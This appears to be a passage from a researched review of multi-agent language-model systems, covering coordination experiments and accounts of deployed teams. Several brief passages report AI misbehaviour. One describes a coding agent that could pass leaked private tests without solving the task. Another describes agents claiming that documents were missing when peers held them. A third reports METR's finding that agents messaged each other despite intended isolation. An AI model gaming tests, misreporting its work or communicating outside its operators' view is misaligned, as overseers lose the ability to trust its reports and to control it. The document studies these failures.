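| Median result | Work assigned in advance | Work divided by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent. Its members overwrote one another's edits, replaced files that a teammate had finished, and started functions before the ones they depended on existed. They also spent more rounds exchanging messages without completing any work. The team's one advantage was that a fast agent could take over work that a slow one had not started.

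An advance assignment is a joint plan in the sense of team theory, given to every agent before work begins. In this study the experimenters supplied the plan, so the comparison leaves out the time a coordinating agent would need to make one and the mistakes it might make. The agents also received a list of which subtasks depended on which. In a real project, someone has to discover these dependencies, often partway through.

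Larger teams also use more tokens. On the serial jobs, teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent on average and were only 1.13 times as fast. In self-organised teams, token use rose with team size but speed did not. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. Eight is not necessarily the best team size, because total token use keeps rising in larger teams and tokens per agent do not measure how well the application works.

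Mieczkowski and colleagues also point out where the analogy fails. Agents write to each other in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, rather than in the fixed formats computers use. An agent can also deliver a function that runs but computes the wrong thing, whereas theories of computer networks usually assume well-defined failures such as crashes. This makes some standard remedies less reliable. For example, a network can give a slow task to several machines and accept the first result, which is safe if every result is correct, but an agent may finish first because it was careless. The experiments did not test how well teams recover from such faults.

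### Which architecture suits which task

Amdahl's law implies that extra agents on a serial job are merely idle. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found that they can also make the job fail. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their results without comparing them.
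- In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, all agents exchange messages with one another over several rounds.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also allows some direct messages between the other agents.

Kim and colleagues ran these designs on six benchmarks with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which gave 260 combinations. Every design had the same tools, prompts and total iteration limit, so each team member had fewer iterations than an agent working alone. The table shows how the average success rates of the worst and best team designs differed from a single agent's.

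| Task | Worst team design | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% (independent) | +81% (centralised) |
| Finding information on the web | −35% (independent) | +9% (decentralised) |
| Office tasks | −11% (independent) | +6% (decentralised) |
| Command-line tasks | −19% (centralised) | +2% (independent) |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −70% (independent) | −39% (hybrid) |

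In financial analysis, a single agent searched sources one at a time and covered few of them in depth. A team could examine several kinds of source at once, and centralised teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63%.

Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting. Only the third did necessary work, and the messages between agents used up part of the budget. The single agent succeeded 57% of the time and the team 28%. Part of this loss came from dividing a fixed number of iterations among several agents, so it might have been smaller with a larger budget.

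Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. On their office tasks, however, a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time and a decentralised team 66.4%. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicts the best architecture for 87% of the combinations held back to test it.

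They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are easy to misread because they are estimates, based on token logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Measured more directly, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The independent teams also had no way to catch errors, because their final step did not compare the agents' answers or take a vote.

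The strongest models in the main comparison were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Kim and colleagues found that broadly the same architectures worked better with newer models. The size of each gain or loss is less likely to hold, because it depends on how well a single agent does. The software and command-line results are also imprecise, because each combination covered only 20 tasks, so one task changes the success rate by five percentage points.

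### What a coordinator tells each agent

A centralised team works well only if the coordinator gives each member the right information. Sun and colleagues found that most models do this poorly, and recorded the models' mistakes. Each of their 110 scenarios had two to six roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information, including one piece that was useless to every role.

When asked to assign information to roles, the average model sent an item to a role that did not need it about 2.2 times per scenario, compared with about 0.5 times for GPT-5.5. Some of these mistakes defeat the purpose of dividing the work. For example, a programming agent that receives the private tests intended for a testing agent can write code that passes them without solving the problem.

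Models also left out information that a role needed. Reviewing agents did not receive the shared background to the task in 17 to 45% of cases, depending on how the roles were arranged. Some models made few leaks but still left out needed information. Gemini 3.1 Pro made just 24.5 leaks per 100 answers but passed only 20% of the assignment tests, so at least 55 of every 100 answers must have failed only because something was missing.

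Coordinators also mistakenly told one agent to write a file that belonged to another, and some put the instruction to read a file inside that same file, where the agent would find it too late.

### Coordinating with neighbours only

Some teams have no coordinator, and each agent can communicate with only a few others. Graph colouring is a standard test for such teams. Each agent is a point in a network and must choose a different colour from every agent linked to it. The colours might stand for time slots on shared machines, where linked agents must not use the same slot.

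With only local information, the agents can get stuck where no single change helps, as in the earlier problem of running different program versions on linked nodes. Simultaneous changes can also add conflicts. If four agents in a row have chosen red, blue, blue and red, and both blue agents switch to red at once, all four are red. The agents can avoid this by taking turns. If there are more colours than any agent has neighbours, an agent can always find a free colour, so one round of turns removes every conflict.

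The *AgentsNet* benchmark (2025) gives language models tasks of this kind. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, used it to find out which positions in a network a team's strongest members should hold. They tested networks of 8 to 50 agents, some running a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and others a weaker version with 1.5 billion. They kept the mix of models fixed and changed only the positions of the stronger agents.

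Networks with the strong agents at the centre had 1.5 fewer conflicts than networks with them at the edge when there were 8 agents, and 10.6 fewer when there were 50. Liu and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows with scale, but larger networks also have more links on which conflicts can occur. The difference per agent was about 0.2 at both sizes.

A central position also gives an agent's mistakes more influence. In another of their experiments, 24 agents each held a different clue to a hidden-profile task, and a confident agent with the wrong answer was at the centre. A filter selected which messages each agent saw based on the sender's prominence. When it let through only messages from the most prominent senders, the group followed the mistaken agent. Letting through messages from more senders raised accuracy by 64 percentage points.

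Liu and colleagues explain such results with the effective sample size. If agent i's initial evidence has weight qᵢ in the group's final estimate, the group has the accuracy of

N = 1 / Σ qᵢ²

independent and equally weighted sources. A hundred agents with equal weights count as 100 sources, but if two of them have half the weight each, the group counts as only two. An uneven network wastes evidence even without a filter. Suppose nine agents each hear only a tenth, who hears all of them, and every agent gives equal weight to everyone it hears. After a long discussion, the ten agents count as only 3.6 sources.

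As a remedy, Liu and colleagues reduce the weight of any sender that takes up a large share of the group's attention. On the hidden-profile tasks, this raised accuracy from 10% to 61% during the discussion. The correction would also reduce the influence of a central agent that was right, unless the designer knew which agents were more reliable and set the weights to match.

Because the experimenters imposed the filter themselves, the results apply to systems that select which messages an agent sees. They show little about how a model divides its attention when it can read everything. The agents also used much smaller models than the current leading ones.

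### Stronger models or better rules

The operator of a failing team can switch to a stronger model or change the rules for passing information between agents. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compares these options. It considers four places where a team can fail. Evidence may not reach the agent that decides. False or repeated reports may be counted as good evidence. The shared record may be out of date or contain deliberate misreports. The deciding agent may have the right evidence in a form it cannot use well. To check that a rule works for the supposed reason, Han also tested versions that kept the same procedure but made its key signal useless.

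In one test, 16 cards each carried a clue about which of 12 answers was correct. Teams of three workers with two cards each found the right answer in 26% of cases, partly because some cards went to more than one worker. With four cards each, they reached 96%. Teams of four workers who held all 16 cards between them were always right. When rules required every card to be collected and checked, a model with 8 billion parameters was 58 percentage points more accurate than one with 70 billion that made the same number of calls without those rules and so could miss clues.

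Rules also helped when several reports repeated the same false clue. Voting and debate did not correct the error because the reports were not independent. When the rules required checking each report against the original record, the smaller model beat the larger one by 68 points. In a separate test with one false report in the correct format, checking the report's content gave accuracy 50 points higher than checking its format.

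Han studied misreporting with simulated agents that could profit from false reports. Inspecting 10% of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, a larger gain than somewhat better private information produced. Penalties had no effect when inspections could not detect false reports.

Unlike the simulated agents, the Llama and Mistral models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment could not show whether inspections would restrain a model that would otherwise deceive. The coding and colouring experiments are similarly limited. All their agents worked towards the same goal, so the results may not carry over to nodes that serve competing users.

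Some rules become unnecessary as models improve. In three tests where a model could work out the same information from the raw messages, the rules helped DeepSeek V3.2 greatly, Gemini 2.5 Pro less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 not at all. These comparisons used only ten cases per test, and newer models have since replaced all three models. The results still suggest a distinction between rules that organise information a model already has, which a stronger model may not need, and rules that supply information it lacks.

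The form of the evidence can also matter. Models answered about 7 percentage points more accurately when they read the selected passages in order than when they received the same passages as a graph of connections. However, in a test with inspected reports, rewriting the accepted records as a tidy summary made no detectable difference.

### Right answers that leave wrong records

Most of these experiments end once the team has finished a short job, so they can miss errors that matter only when someone uses the team's records again. For example, a disaster-response team may correctly answer a question about the north side of a city while its notes contain a false claim about the east side. Wan, Wu and colleagues call this an off-query failure in *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026). It is especially serious for nodes without shared memory, since the notes may be all that the next session receives.

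Wan and colleagues built tests from medical cases and disaster reports. They divided the facts among several agents, gave one agent false evidence for a wrong answer, and added false statements to the agents' shared notes. Across seven models and three sets of cases, teams answered 64.7% of the questions correctly but identified the misleading agent only 14.3% of the time. Their reconstructed notes scored 43.1% for keeping facts and removing false statements.

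The scores for the questions and the notes are not directly comparable. A team could guess the answers to the multiple-choice questions, but its score for the notes fell whenever a true fact was missing. Dividing the facts among GPT-4o agents reduced the score for the notes by about a third even when all the facts were true, so a low score doesn't mean that most of the notes were false.

False facts can also remain hidden when a team answers correctly. In the medical cases, they appeared in 61 to 72% of the explanations for wrong answers and 14 to 19% of those for right ones. Teams often answered correctly because the question did not depend on the false facts. Wan and colleagues then took 100 cases in which the answer was right but the notes still contained false information, and asked for a broader plan covering diagnosis and treatment. In 43 of them, the plan was inconsistent with one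 based on reliable notes, though some of these differences may be ordinary variation between two plans for the same patient.

Their remedy, ReGround, checks the evidence before the agents rely on the shared notes:

1. The agents compare their private evidence without seeing the notes, look for contradictions, and identify the source with the least support from the others.
2. The system checks each fact in the notes against the remaining evidence and deletes those without support.
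3. The system adds the trusted private evidence to the notes and answers the question from the result.

On one set of medical cases, ReGround raised GPT-5's score for the notes from 33.2% to 78.7%. The share of correct answers rose only from 86.2% to 88.9%, so a developer who measured only the answers would have seen little reason to use ReGround.

The main tests had exactly one misleading agent, which made the source of the false evidence easier to find. ReGround also raised performance from 45.2% to 60.8% when several agents had false information, and from 26.4% to 49.7% when the false information was spread across the agents.

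## Observations of deployed agent systems

The experiments in the last two sections mostly used short jobs with known answers. Developers who run teams of agents on real work, sometimes for weeks or months, publish accounts of what failed and how they fixed it. These reports cover problems that a short test cannot produce, such as notes that go out of date. But they rarely compare systems that differ in only one respect, and outsiders can seldom check their figures. Most come from companies that sell the models or tools described and have little reason to write about projects they gave up.

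### Two accounts from June 2025

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that answers research questions by searching the web and other sources. A lead agent plans the search and saves the plan outside its context window (the text a model can read at once), because part of that text is lost once it exceeds 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then starts several subagents, which search in parallel with separate contexts and return condensed findings.

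On Anthropic's internal test, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the search, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

The team also used far more computation. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. Anthropic says such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens, and found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results on BrowseComp, a public test of web research. The 90.2% therefore reflects both the division of work and the greater token use.

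Early versions of the system divided work poorly among subagents. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The lead agent now gives each subagent an objective, an output format, suggested sources and the limits of its task.

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, advises against dividing work in this way. It gives the example of two subagents building a copy of Flappy Bird. One misunderstands its instructions and draws a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that doesn't move like the original. Giving both agents the full history of the task would prevent such misunderstandings, but the bird and the background could still clash because neither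 agent sees what the other is doing. Every action involves unstated decisions, and agents working in parallel may decide differently. The repair nodes that follow different conventions and earn 2.8 fail for the same reason.

Yan therefore recommended a single agent with one continuous context, plus a second model to condense the history if it grows too long. He supported this with examples and his company's experience, without measurements.

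The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic warned that most coding tasks have fewer independent parts than research, and that multi-agent systems are a poor fit for tasks in which all the agents need the same context. Yan accepted subagents that only answer questions. Search agents that duplicate each other's work waste tokens, while coding agents that make incompatible assumptions damage the product. This difference is consistent with the controlled comparison by Kim and colleagues, in which teams of agents helped with financial analysis but not with repairing software.

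Cognition revised its advice in April 2026. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that multi-agent systems now work in practice if only one agent writes and the others contribute advice or checks. In one such system, a reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each change Devin proposes, and about 58% of these bugs are severe.

This reviewer works best when it shares no context with the programmer beforehand, an exception to Yan's first principle of 2025. Yan explains that models make worse decisions as their contexts fill up, and that a reviewer that has not seen the user's instructions can question them. This is a practical reason to limit what an agent knows, though the programmer still needs its fuller context to decide which of the reviewer's objections to accept. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer with shared context and does not say how many of the reported bugs were false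 alarms.

### A compiler written through a shared repository

Anthropic tested the harder case, in which many agents write at once. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine code. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. Each session began with no memory of the others. No agent assigned the work, and the agents could not message each other. They coordinated through a git repository, which stores a project's files and history and merges changes from different contributors.

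1. A session starts in a fresh, isolated environment with its own copy of the repository. The agent reads the descriptions and progress files that earlier sessions left.
2. It chooses a task and claims it by adding a small text file to a folder of current tasks. If two agents claim the same task, git accepts only the first claim, and the second agent has to choose another.
3. It works on the task. When it gets stuck on a bug, it often keeps a list of failed approaches and remaining work for later sessions.
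4. It fetches the other agents' changes, merges them with its own, uploads the result and deletes its claim.
5. A new session starts, and the cycle repeats.

Running agents in parallel worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped helping when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was one large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one would have.

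Identical copies with identical inputs tend to choose the same action. To avoid this, Carlini gave his agents different inputs. For each attempt, his software compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the remaining files with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, those remaining files did not contain the bug. If it failed, the agent could narrow the search by moving more files to GCC. Different agents then found different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs required another search method.

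Carlini used a similar idea for routine tests. Each agent could run a random sample of 1% or 10% of them. An agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell whether its latest change had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered the whole set.

Near the end of the project, new features often broke existing ones. Carlini added automatic checks that blocked such changes, but he could not fully overcome the remaining limitations. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines, cost just under $20,000 and can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor. Its programs run slower than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off, and it relies on GCC for one part of booting Linux on ordinary PCs.

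Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the project's code and was generally impressed. His review doesn't show how much the 16 agents gained by working in parallel, which would require a comparison with one agent given the same budget. Yan adds that a compiler has a simple, checkable test of success, which most real software lacks.

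### A browser written by planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, reported a larger project in January and February 2026. Hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, says Cursor first let agents with equal roles coordinate through one shared file. An agent had to lock the file before claiming a task, so that no two agents could change the file at once.

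Cursor's agents held the lock on their shared file too long, failed to release it, or edited the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Carlini's agents also used locks, but each lock covered only one task, whereas all of Cursor's agents had to wait for the same file. That may explain the different results, although the projects and models also differed.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's write only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, because no agent was responsible for the whole.

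Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the final design in more detail. Agents have separate roles. A planner divides the project into tasks and can hand a large area to another planner. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the repository and does not communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends a single report to the planner that requested the task, with its results, concerns, unexpected findings and departures from the plan. Planners can then revise the plan without reading everything their workers did.

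Cursor also tried an agent that checked and merged all the work, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors caused similar delays, because many agents would try to fix the same small mistake. Cursor removed the merging agent, accepted a small, steady rate of errors, and suggested that an agent clean up a copy before any release. At its peak the system recorded about 1,000 changes an hour. Lin says that Cursor never intended the browser for outside use and expected its code to have flaws, so the number of changes measures activity more than quality.

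### How records change the model

A file can restore some of the information that a forgetful agent would otherwise lose. In the repair system, a note from node 1 that names the cause of the fault raises the best payoff from 8.8 to 10. To restore perfect recall in general, the nodes would have to record everything they observed and did, without errors, and later nodes would have to read it all.

Real records fall short of this, and some faults do more damage than others. Suppose the note names the wrong part with probability e. If node 1 leaves every fault for step 2 and node 2 trusts the note, the expected payoff is

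10(1 − e)

This exceeds the 8.8 that the nodes can earn without a note only if e is below 0.12. Now suppose that the note is always right but is missing with probability m, in which case node 2 repairs the database. The expected payoff is

10(1 − m) + 6m = 10 − 4m

This exceeds 8.8 as long as m is below 0.3. The system tolerates more missing notes than wrong ones because node 2 can detect a missing note. An outdated note with no date is as misleading as a wrong one.

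*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which Codex agents wrote about a million lines of code for an internal product over five months, while a few engineers set the tasks. The engineers first put all their guidance in one large file. It soon filled up with outdated rules, and agents could not tell which ones still applied. The file also took up so much context that agents missed important constraints.

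The engineers replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that points to an organised set of documents. Automatic checks look for missing links and outdated pages, and an agent regularly compares the documents with what the code does and proposes corrections. Lin reports a simpler precaution, having agents rewrite their working notes frequently rather than adding to them.

Records can also be incomplete. Lopopolo notes that agents cannot use a decision made in a chat thread until someone puts it in the repository. The code is also a record, and its mistakes can spread because agents imitate the code they find. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they wrote down general rules and had agents search for violations. Lopopolo gives no error rates from before and after these changes, and he warns against assuming that the results carry over to projects without similar preparation.

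Even an accurate repository does not give coding agents common knowledge, because they usually work on separate copies, which go out of date as soon as another agent uploads a change.

### Classifying failures

Individual reports show that a failure can happen, but not how common it is. Cemri and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an early version, based on more than 200 traces, or complete logs of runs, from seven software frameworks. Cemri and colleagues used grounded theory, deriving their categories from the data instead of choosing them in advance. Annotators labelled traces independently, discussed disagreements and refined the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cemri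 and colleagues also developed a language-model annotator to label larger numbers of runs.

The failures fell into 14 kinds, in three groups. Problems with the specification of the task or the agents' roles accounted for 41.77% of failures, misalignment between agents for 36.94%, and poor checking of results for 21.30%. These percentages are shares of the failures and do not measure how often a system fails.

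"Misalignment between agents" also covers more than a lack of shared information. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST and lists a total of 32.3% for this group. The group includes straying from the task (7.4%), which a single agent could also do, as well as failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting a conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) and withholding information (0.8%).

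The figure for withholding looks surprisingly low beside HiddenBench, where failure to share facts was the main problem. One possible reason is that agents have little to withhold unless someone divides the evidence among them. Another is that a reader of a log can easily miss a fact that nobody mentioned, whereas the HiddenBench researchers knew which facts each agent held. Small differences between categories also call for caution, since *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when they judge the same output by the same definitions.

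Agents that serve different principals can fail in further ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had private documents and tools, and the agents shared no files. The 488 scenarios were artificial, but the researchers could compare an agent's claims with what it and its peers actually had.

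Agents often ignored a directory of available peers unless their instructions said that a peer held a missing document. In one legal case, an agent reported that two items had not been provided, although peers it had never contacted held both. Lead agents also submitted their work before replies arrived, and did so more often in larger teams. In other runs, two parties filed conflicting records of the same matter. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent checking a peer's factual claim against a source. A false entry in one agent's record can therefore spread unless the system itself checks it.

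### What agents write to one another

In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) studied the content of agents' messages. They ran teams of three Qwen2.5 agents for three rounds on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and code, producing 41,330 traces. Two people developed five categories from a sample of 400 traces: an answer, reasoning, verification of reasoning or an answer, a reference to another agent's contribution, and a statement that the answer has not changed. GPT-4o then labelled every trace, and its labels matched human labels 92% of the time on a test sample.

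Most messages contained reasoning, and most contained an answer. The rest of their content depended heavily on the team's design, as the table shows. Each range covers both models and all three subjects.

| Team design | Messages that verify something | Messages that refer to another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agents answer in turn, without roles | 0–1% | 0–7% |
| Agents answer in turn, with roles | 16–26% | 1–15% |
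| Two agents debate before a judge | 30–44% | 21–50% |
| All agents see all answers, then agree or vote | 0–10% | 0–30% |

In the last design, agents saw all their teammates' answers, but on general-knowledge questions at most about 1% of messages mentioned those answers. Agents may have used answers they did not mention, so these figures do not measure how much the agents influenced one another.

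Chun and Ahmed removed one category of content at a time from the messages and reran the tasks to find out which content matters. They conclude that reasoning and verification are critical, but their results are mixed. On mathematics, removing reasoning lowered one Qwen model's accuracy by 18.6 percentage points when its agents had roles and raised it by 18.1 points when they did not. Removing verification often raised accuracy.

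Some of the effects are too large to be explained by the content that was removed. In one design, removing references to other agents apparently lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by 31 points, although fewer than one message in a thousand contained such a reference. The study's counts of each kind of message content are therefore more reliable than its estimates of how much each kind contributes to accuracy. All the agents received the same question, so the study does not show what agents write when each has different evidence.

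Chun and Ahmed chose which agents could read which messages, but in a deployed system the agents and their developers may not know exactly what the nodes share. Yan reports that managing agents wrongly assume they share information with the agents they start. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents had exchanged messages even though their operators meant to isolate them. Developers therefore need to check that nodes are separate.
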